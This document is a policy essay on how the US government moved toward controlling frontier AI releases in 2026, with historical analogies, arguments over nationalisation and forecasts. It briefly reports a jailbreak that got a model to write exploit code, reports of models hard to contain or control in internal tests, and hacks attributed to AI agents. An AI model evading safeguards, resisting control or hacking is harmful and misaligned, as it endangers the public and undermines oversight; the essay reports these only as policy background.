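The AI events of 2026 began on 7 April, before any disaster had happened, when Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers obtained similar tools.

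The Trump administration had previously dismissed AI safety measures, but by early May it was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). An early draft of an executive order would reportedly have made vetting mandatory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

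Officials disagreed about how far to go and who should be in charge, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over, and the treasury secretary was leading much of the response to Mythos. Under the resulting draft, the government would ask developers to share their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 90 days before release.

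Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Semafor attributes their success partly to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

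Anthropic, OpenAI and some of Trump's supporters had favoured the order. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked him in an open letter to have powerful models tested and approved before release, which was more than the draft required. A day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing.

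On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order in private. Both versions called the framework voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, but the new one cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Sacks called the new period a "game changer" because developers could share a model while completing their other checks, so the review would not delay a release (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). The last-minute calls therefore delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review.

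Opponents of regulation probably won more in the period before 21 May, when mandatory vetting disappeared from the drafts. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, influenced an order that prohibited mandatory licensing. If they were responsible for the prohibition, they secured it before anyone called the president, because the May draft already contained it.

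It is less clear why Trump signed after all. Security officials still wanted to examine models like Mythos, and the shorter period may have let him accept their argument without appearing to overrule Sacks.

The order gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks. Under the order, the agency's director uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

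Much of this was ready before Mythos. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) traces the framework to voluntary testing commitments that developers made to the Biden White House in 2023, and the Commerce Department's testing centre already had agreements with several companies. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for mandatory testing had also been ready since September 2025, but the administration did not take it up. As Kingdon's theory predicts, having a finished bill was not enough without a president who wanted it.

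Senator Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI development. The following month, officials twice kept a finished model from most of its intended customers, which supported Thierer's view more than Sanders's.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as its restricted Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on 12 June and responded by withdrawing both models from all users.

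Anthropic objected that the bypass was too narrow to justify a recall. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for outsiders to check.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who was less sympathetic and said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic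 had publicised Mythos as a warning, which helped to justify the restrictions on the company.

The Commerce Department acted without a well-prepared legal tool. The export rules were a strained fit, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025. Kingdon's theory is a poor guide to a case like this because he based it largely on domestic legislation, which moves slowly. A department that can act by sending one letter doesn't have to wait for a finished proposal.

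The lack of preparation still affected the result. Officials and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only afterwards. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If such a scale had existed in May, Anthropic could have used it to argue for a smaller fix, or officials to defend the restriction.

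Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power for government research. It asked for binding rules that would apply equally to every frontier developer but did not get them.

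While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

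OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of the model to selected customers after giving officials the customers' names and receiving feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company said the strongest version, Sol, had not reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its own safety policy. It described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

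OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the Fable 5 order, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, and refusing would have been risky. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 after further testing, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

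Higgs's ratchet describes these weeks fairly well. The export controls lasted 18 days and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 about two weeks, but the government kept its early access and a say in who receives a powerful model first. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government also planned to show the details of its testing framework only to participating companies, which makes the arrangement harder for opponents to challenge. The arrangement could still be short-lived, because a later president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

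The next crisis might produce more binding measures. In *New AI Executive Order*, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) expected debate over mandatory review to return if AI contributed to a major security breach. The hacks by OpenAI's agents later that summer revived the debate, but the September accord was again voluntary, even though supporters of mandatory review had bills ready.

### Four possible triggers

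The Cairo Review article lists four developments that could move Washington from controlling AI releases to taking part in AI development, or even to ownership. Some have already partly happened.

One possible trigger is a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking, biology or automated research, especially if its developer admits that general release would be unsafe. For hacking, this has largely happened. Anthropic withheld Mythos because general release would be unsafe, and the government responded with the June order and two restrictions on releases. The order lets the NSA's director set the threshold through a classified process, so officials can now decide when a model has crossed it.

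Reports from November 2026 suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI now have models well beyond Mythos. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The known response so far has come from the companies, and no official has announced a takeover or a new legal power because of these models.

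Another trigger is military dependence. If armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on frontier models for hacking, targeting or early warning, they will want guaranteed access and the power to overrule the developer. In June the NSA was reported to be using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and the Cairo Review article states that Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. But the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work, which it probably would not have done if it needed the company. The armed forces may be coming to depend on frontier AI while still being able to replace any one supplier. That would give officials much more reason to secure access to several developers' models than to buy one developer.

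A geopolitical shock could be a Chinese breakthrough, the discovery that a rival has been training models on a large overseas cluster, or evidence that a rival has combined frontier AI with its military in a threatening way. Nothing of that size has happened. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 was a smaller shock, and no government takeover of an American developer followed. Trump cited China as his reason for postponing the May order. Foreign competition can be an argument against state control as well as for it, so advocates can't count on a Chinese success to help their side.

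The last trigger is loss of visibility, when officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability, or cannot evaluate it independently. The November reports matter most here, though they don't show that the government was unaware of the companies' strongest models, because officials may well have received private briefings on them. But the 30-day period in the June order is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and Anthropic's promise of early access also covers only models it intends to release. Developers may consult the government about a model still in development, but the order doesn't require them to. A company could therefore keep its most dangerous model for its own research, and the 30-day period would never begin.

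If officials discovered only after an accident that a developer had been using an unreleased model, they would have good reason to demand access to everything the companies were training. To prepare for that, advocates could draft a rule now that treats a developer's own use of a model as a release.

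## How opponents and AI companies delay or redirect control

Opponents of state control of AI also try to influence officials. They can argue that control would do harm, sue the officials who impose it, make other concessions to reduce the demand for it, or propose a milder rule instead. AI companies use all of these methods, but they do not always oppose control. A developer may resist one agency while asking another for rules, and it may welcome a law that also binds its competitors.

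### Thierer's case against control

Adam Thierer made one of the fullest arguments against state control in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He rejects full nationalisation, small government stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" because each would let officials influence decisions that he thinks should be left to competition.

Nobody knows in advance which companies or methods will succeed. Companies find out by trying ideas and losing money on the ones that fail. A few years ago, the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI developers. Officials who co-owned the industry would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and Thierer expects them to protect the companies they already know.

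In support, he cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, and concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. A government that owned shares in an AI developer would have a more direct conflict of interest, because a safety ruling against the developer would reduce the value of the government's investment.

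Thierer cites more recent evidence that state control politicises technology. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. If the government held a stake in AI developers, officials could put similar pressure on them over their models' answers. Thierer thinks that a variety of competing models is the best protection against this, and that the United States would lose its lead if it copied China's centralised approach.

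Other opponents cite the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, as a warning. In 2024 OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, criticised a researcher's proposal to follow the commission's model, with the government owning AI infrastructure and private companies operating it. The site argued that such policies had stifled innovation before. The commission also had a conflict of interest, because it had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate regulator.

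Supporters of federal oversight cite the same history in its favor. The National Interest (2025) credits generations of American leadership in nuclear technology to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the industry to private companies under a single federal regulator. This example supports regulation more than state ownership, because the law loosened the state's monopoly.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the American AI industry is not a free market. It says companies have used the race with China to resist a federal privacy law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill, while benefiting from public investment and subsidies. If that is right, the public already supports these companies and could reasonably attach conditions to that support. But Chinese competition may still be real even if companies benefit from talking about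 it.

Thierer's examples of political pressure count most against control by a president or the president's appointees. An independent commission might resist such pressure better, although the Civil Aeronautics Board was one too. Avoiding public ownership would not keep politics out of AI, because officials have already held back models made by companies in which the government has no stake.

Opponents also argue that the industry may change before the government can fix it. Reason notes that many people in the 2010s thought Facebook's dominance would last unless Washington intervened, but then teenagers lost interest in it. A government that bought half of today's leading AI companies might likewise find it had bought the wrong ones. This is a good reply to complaints about market power but not to concerns about safety, because a dangerous model remains dangerous even if its developer loses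 its customers a year later.

R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) makes one of the weaker objections to Senator Sanders's ownership bill, that the tax would take money unprofitable developers need to reinvest. The bill would take shares rather than cash. It could still hurt research, because investors who had just lost half their holdings might refuse to put in more.

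### What AT&T's concession bought

A company can sometimes avoid control by giving up something less important. In 1913 the Justice Department was pursuing the telephone company AT&T for buying up competitors, and the Post Office wanted to take over its business. Governments ran the telephone systems in most other countries, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson thought the American government should do the same. On 1 December he disclosed that his department had been studying a takeover since June.

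On 19 December an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general a letter now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies, and to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. The letter settled the antitrust case. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), it also diverted President Wilson's interest in public ownership. Burleson met Wilson a few days later and came away reluctant to press the issue.

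The concession was probably not the only reason a takeover was delayed. Wilson had already argued in a book that regulation was usually better than public ownership. AT&T also campaigned for a private monopoly under government regulation, and devoted 34 pages of its annual report to the subject. Burleson still sent the Senate a report of almost 150 pages in favour of a takeover in January 1914.

How much AT&T gave up is disputed. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* says the company gave up very little to avoid a breakup and a takeover. Pai (2013) agrees in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai*, noting that Western Union was never a serious competitor in long-distance calls and that AT&T later swapped territories with the independents instead of competing with them.

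But AT&T bought far fewer telephone lines after 1912. According to figures in the History of Computer Communications, it bought about 136,000 in 1912, 19,000 in 1913 and no more than about 34,000 a year from 1914 to 1916. The drop began before Kingsbury wrote his letter, so the antitrust investigation probably caused part of it. Still, AT&T seems to have given up several years of expansion.

The concession had helped AT&T delay government control for about four and a half years, but it did not protect the company once the United States was at war. In June 1918 Burleson told Congress that the government needed control of the network to keep spies from using it, and he warned that a strike could paralyse communications. AT&T's promises about competition addressed neither concern. After Wilson endorsed the takeover, the House approved it by 222 votes to 4, and the government took control at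 the end of July.

Lawsuits did not stop the takeover either. When Burleson raised telephone charges, state regulators won injunctions against the increases in ten states. In June 1919 the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions 8–1, holding that the war power allowed Congress to take over the network and set even local rates. Anthropic defeated one of the Pentagon's designations because officials had exceeded a statute, but a lawsuit is much less useful when Congress has clearly authorised control. Public anger over the telephone charges was more effective. Unions, state regulators and the companies asked Congress to end the takeover, and the network returned to private hands on 31 July 1919.

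AT&T had meanwhile influenced how the government ran the network. When Burleson brought up compensation, the company's president, Theodore Vail, told him, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson came to treat Vail as a confidential adviser. The government guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend and accepted the risk of losses, and from January 1919 a board of industry executives managed the system. Burleson also pushed competing companies to merge, which Vail had wanted all along.

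AT&T kept many of the higher charges after the takeover, and the experience discredited public ownership for decades. In 1921 Congress ended the Kingsbury restrictions, and over the next 13 years the Interstate Commerce Commission approved 271 of 274 acquisitions. AT&T may have gained more by cooperating with the takeover than by making the concession that delayed it.

OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake has a similar limitation. It answers the complaint that the public gets too little of AI's profits, but it would not reassure an official who fears that hackers will misuse a model. It could even lead to more control. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) argues that governments with small stakes consistently interfere in business decisions. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) sees the offer as an attempt to appease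 Trump. It adds that investors who had attacked President Biden's mild AI policies were not complaining about Trump's demands for shares. Some opponents may therefore object less to government control than to who exercises it.

### Regulation as a substitute or a first step

Milder regulation can satisfy people who would otherwise demand state control. AT&T hoped it would when, under Vail, it dropped its opposition to government oversight and accepted regulated prices. Regulation also created agencies with their own reasons to oppose public ownership. By 1919, 45 states had commissions to set telephone rates, but the federal takeover had deprived them of that power, and the chairman of Wisconsin's commission urged Congress to return the network to its owners.

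Radio regulation instead made it easier for the state to take control. The Radio Act of 1912, which required stations to have licences, also let the president close or take over stations in wartime. Wilson used that power on the day the United States entered the war in April 1917. The Navy took over more than 50 commercial radio stations and closed the rest, then tried unsuccessfully to make its control permanent. Wilson had no such power over telephones, which stayed private for almost 16 more months.

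There are already signs that mild AI rules can grow. In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim reported in May 2026 that people were discussing how states could go further, with safety standards and compulsory outside evaluations. He argued that each new state law strengthens safety advocates' position in Washington. In a July column that appears in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute warned that an informal security review can hold up a model with little public explanation. He thought a wealthy developer might cope with the delay but a start-up could not. Pethokoukis's example shows how a review can become a power to delay, though neither example shows that regulation leads to nationalisation.

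To find out which effect is larger, researchers could compare legislatures that narrowly passed modest AI laws with similar ones that narrowly rejected them. If modest laws are a substitute for tougher measures, support for those measures should fall where the laws passed and stay lower after a serious incident. If modest laws are a first step toward tougher measures, the new agencies should gain staff and money, and officials should use the agencies' records and emergency powers when something goes wrong.

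Such a study would need to cover a crisis as well as quiet years. A modest law might make control less likely in most years by removing the political demand for it, yet make control much easier in an emergency. American states could provide some evidence, since California, Illinois and New York have passed AI safety laws. But those states were probably more willing to regulate than others to begin with, and a state's tougher rules would be little help in predicting whether the federal government would take over a developer.

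### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. The company said it had based the draft on a framework it published in June. Quartz (2026) reported that around that time Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which private companies make under binding safety rules.

The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the June framework covered only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who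 found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the US government could block a model only if a catastrophe were foreseeable and imminent, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. No other agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

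Anthropic had good reason to want these limits, because in June the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models just by sending a letter. Under the draft, officials would probably have had to persuade a judge that a jailbreak, which Anthropic considered minor, threatened a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the new procedure would replace the department's export-control powers or only add to them.

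Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the threshold is very high and that the list of risks leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. The $1 billion figure may be less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for hacking, since the White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion in damage. The word "imminent" could be a bigger problem, because officials might know that a model could help someone make a biological weapon without knowing of anyone who was about to try.

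Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Anthropic could reply that its bill is a strong federal law, though its critics deny this. The Next Web reported in October that the company had conceded the wording was "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. Bullock's *Congress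 Should Do Something* (2026) had raised a similar problem with another bill, the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered that bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

Anthropic's draft could be both a substitute for stronger control and a step towards it. It would stop the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from suspending models, and might persuade some legislators that they had done enough. But it would give the Commerce Department regular information about each large developer and a legal procedure for halting a model. A later Congress could make that procedure much stronger by lowering the threshold or deleting the word "imminent".

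The draft may matter most as a source of text for other bills. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites sources who thought only a Senate proposal from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance before 2027.

### What Altman, Musk and Karp said

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, several technology executives spoke publicly about nationalisation. An executive who says the government may take over AI could be predicting a takeover, hoping for one or trying to influence other companies.

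Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. Futurism reported that he told a conference Silicon Valley would bring about nationalisation if it took people's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. The prediction also worked as a tactic, because it gave other companies a reason to cooperate with the Pentagon. Karp did not say he wanted nationalisation. Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media, which suggests he accepted the prediction but does not show whether he would welcome the result.

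Sam Altman came closer to expressing a preference. He said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism presented his remarks as a sign that he expected nationalisation in the long term, although the words it quoted suggest he did not. Casey Newton, co-host of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, thought Altman did not want the government to take over, at least for now. He suggested that an agreement with some protections for Americans, which other AI companies could join, might "release the pressure" on the industry. AT&T had tried something similar in 1913.

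Companies may also overestimate their independence. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that someone asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to AGI. She said no, because "We control which models we deploy." But in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Mulligan may have been right about the contracts, but the government could influence OpenAI's releases without them.

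### How campaigns backfire

Developers who describe their products as weapons may encourage the government to control them. David Sacks made a version of this argument in June 2026, when he complained that AI executives had advertised the technology's dangers. Comparing AI to a weapon suggests that the state should decide who may have it, whereas Amodei's comparison with cars and medicines suggests safety rules for private companies. But a developer that played down a real danger to avoid control would leave officials less able to protect the public.

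Refusing the military's terms can also backfire on an AI company. The Cairo Review argues that disputes like Anthropic's make nationalisation more plausible, and that officials will probably take a harder line once they cannot do without a company's model. In 2026 the Pentagon could still do without Anthropic's model.

Efforts to block regulation can also create new opposition. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei warned that this could produce "the worst of both worlds", with neither state action nor a national policy, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the proposal united the right-wing Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene with the progressive Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and that 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, asked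 Congress to drop it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A year later, Hashim argued that opponents of regulation should have accepted a compromise in 2025, because their bargaining position was weakening as models improved.

Blocking modest rules may also leave officials with only drastic tools in a crisis. In June 2026 no federal AI law let the Commerce Department order Anthropic to repair Fable 5's safeguards by a set date, and the department used export controls instead. A law with milder remedies might have led to a narrower order, though officials could still have chosen export controls. Opponents of regulation had gained years without binding federal rules, while the June controls lasted 18 days.

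## Why it matters whether control comes early or late

If opponents delay state control of AI by two years, more people will know how to build the most capable models by the time officials take control, and more copies of those models will exist. Officials will also know more about what the technology can do and how it goes wrong.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but can't yet foresee which changes it will need. By the time the need is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

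### What changes with the date

A government that acts early can limit how many groups reach AGI. In 2020, authority over OpenAI would have covered the researchers who left to found Anthropic the next year. But officials had little reason to want that authority, because OpenAI's best model could do little more than write plausible paragraphs. By 2026 several large American companies and their Chinese rivals had much of the same knowledge. Officials can still protect weights that only one company holds, but researchers who leave a company still know its training methods.

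An early start also leaves time to correct mistakes. Congress took 28 years to resolve the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. If an AI agency began work a few months before AGI arrived, there would be no time for such a correction.

Early rules can target the wrong thing. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the theory that more training produces more dangerous models. Within a year, OpenAI released a model whose answers improved when it spent more computation on each question, and the threshold did not count that computation. Officials who had waited could have written a rule that accounted for it.

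The date also determines which president designs the system of control. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so control imposed before then would start under him and his appointees. A supporter of state control who distrusts him may prefer to wait, but nobody knows who will come next, and a successor would inherit whatever powers Trump had already established.

Waiting does not by itself make officials more competent, because staff at the small federal centre that tests new models can learn to evaluate them only by getting access to them. The Cairo Review expects the United States and China to err in opposite directions. American companies may keep too much freedom until a crisis forces a rushed, legally improvised intervention. Chinese officials, who began supervising early, may gradually add so much control that they discourage talented people from experimenting.

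The best time to use each government power may therefore differ. Officials risk little by demanding reports and better security early, because both remain useful even if AI develops in an unexpected way, and officials can learn from both what stronger control would involve. A forced merger of developers is much harder to undo, because officials could not easily recreate the separate companies if it went badly.

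### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models already do part of the work of designing their successors. If they come to do most of it, each generation could help build the next one faster, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If developers began to make a year's progress every three months, then while Congress spent a year on a bill, the technology would advance as far as the drafters had expected it to in four years.

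The Cairo Review suggested in June 2026 that this might be less than a year away. It described a single unmistakable moment like the first atomic test as unlikely, so officials who wait for a clear sign may never get one.

Faster research could also widen the gap between developers, because a company could use a new model for its own research before selling access to it. Officials who intervened late might then have to deal with only one important developer. Control would be simpler to arrange, but that developer would have more power to resist it.

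AI companies have asked for rules that would slow this process. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should prove their safeguards before each new threshold. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups cannot.

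Amodei first called for oversight on 12 September, and eleven weeks later there were still no new laws. A compulsory wait between models would be most useful if Congress imposed it before AI did most of the research. If Congress acted later, a developer might already have a lead that the rule could not remove.

### If control is coming anyway

Some advocates argue that control is inevitable, so it is best to start soon and do it well. Aschenbrenner made this argument for a government project. In an appendix to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the same argument for merging all Western AGI development into a single project. It accepts that if a merger is certain, it is better to push for a good version sooner, but it does not think a merger is certain.

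Rising costs are one reason to expect a merger. If each training run needs more money, chips and electricity than the last, eventually only one project may be able to afford the next run. Forethought replies that rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to train and earns $250 billion. Two projects that split the revenue would earn $125 billion each, so both could make a profit. A single project might still be more efficient, but markets do not always produce the most efficient outcome, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

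One developer gaining a decisive lead might have the same effect as a merger. The first company to automate AI research could improve its models so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Forethought is very concerned about this but thinks governments could prevent it by supervising how the leader trains and uses its models, or by requiring it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. Governments could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

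Finally, governments may want to merge developers for national security. Forethought expects heavy government involvement but points out that officials can get it through defence contracts and public-private partnerships instead. Events since 2024 have mostly supported this view. By December 2026 the US government had gained early access to new models and restricted releases by two companies, but it had not merged any developers.

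Forethought's replies are much weaker against the claim that some form of state control is inevitable. Its remedies for a decisive lead are forms of state control, since someone has to force the leader to share its weights. A reader could accept the whole appendix and still expect officials to gain more and more power over AI companies.

Even if a merger were certain, advocacy that only made it happen sooner might do harm. Forethought favours pushing for good versions of a single project, but says it has not seen a plan with nearly strong enough checks on the project's power. Officials who rushed into a single project out of fear of China would be unlikely to devise those checks themselves.

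### A simple model of timing

State control can be almost certain eventually and still unlikely to come before AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that control has a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year if it has not already started. The chance that it starts within four years is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. The chance that it starts within a century is more than 99 per cent.

If advocacy raises the yearly chance of state control from 5 to 6 per cent, the chance of control within four years rises by 3.4 percentage points, to 21.9 per cent (1 − 0.94⁴). So if AGI arrives in four years, the campaign has about a one in 30 chance of bringing about control before AGI that would not otherwise have happened. If AGI arrives in two years, the gain falls to 1.9 points.

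A constant yearly chance is unrealistic, because governments often act in crises. Suppose instead that the whole 18.5 per cent falls in a single crisis year and that control is impossible in the others. The earlier rise from 5 to 6 per cent was an increase of one percentage point, or a fifth. If advocacy raised the chance in the crisis year by a fifth, it would add 3.7 points, rather than the single point it would add if its effect were a fixed amount. Campaigning in the other years would raise the chance of control only if it prepared for the crisis.

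| Illustrative case | Chance of control before AGI | With advocacy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance, AGI in four years | 18.5% | 21.9% | 3.4 |
| Constant yearly chance, AGI in two years | 9.8% | 11.6% | 1.9 |
| One crisis year before AGI, advocacy makes control a fifth more likely | 18.5% | 22.2% | 3.7 |
| One crisis year before AGI, advocacy adds one point | 18.5% | 19.5% | 1.0 |
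| Crisis in the third year, AGI in two years | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Nobody has measured how much a real campaign changes the yearly chance, so the one-point increase is an assumption. The model also treats control as a single event, although governments usually acquire it in stages.

### What forecasters have predicted

Public forecasts give a rough idea of whether 5 per cent a year is reasonable. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) drew 82 forecasters and *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* drew 69. Very few people traded in *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* on Manifold, which uses play money. Kalshi traders risk real money, and PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded the price of one Kalshi contract. At a workshop reported in *The US Government's Role in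 Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy about a level of advanced AI labelled "AIR-10".

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a nationalised organisation | 12% | December 2024 |
| Manifold | The US government assumes ownership or control of a major AI laboratory before 2029 | 23% | September 2025 |
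| Metaculus | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | November 2025 |
| Kalshi, from PredictMarketCap | The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 37% | 18 March 2026 |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | A US government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10, if it is first developed in the US by 2035 | 34% | Undated |

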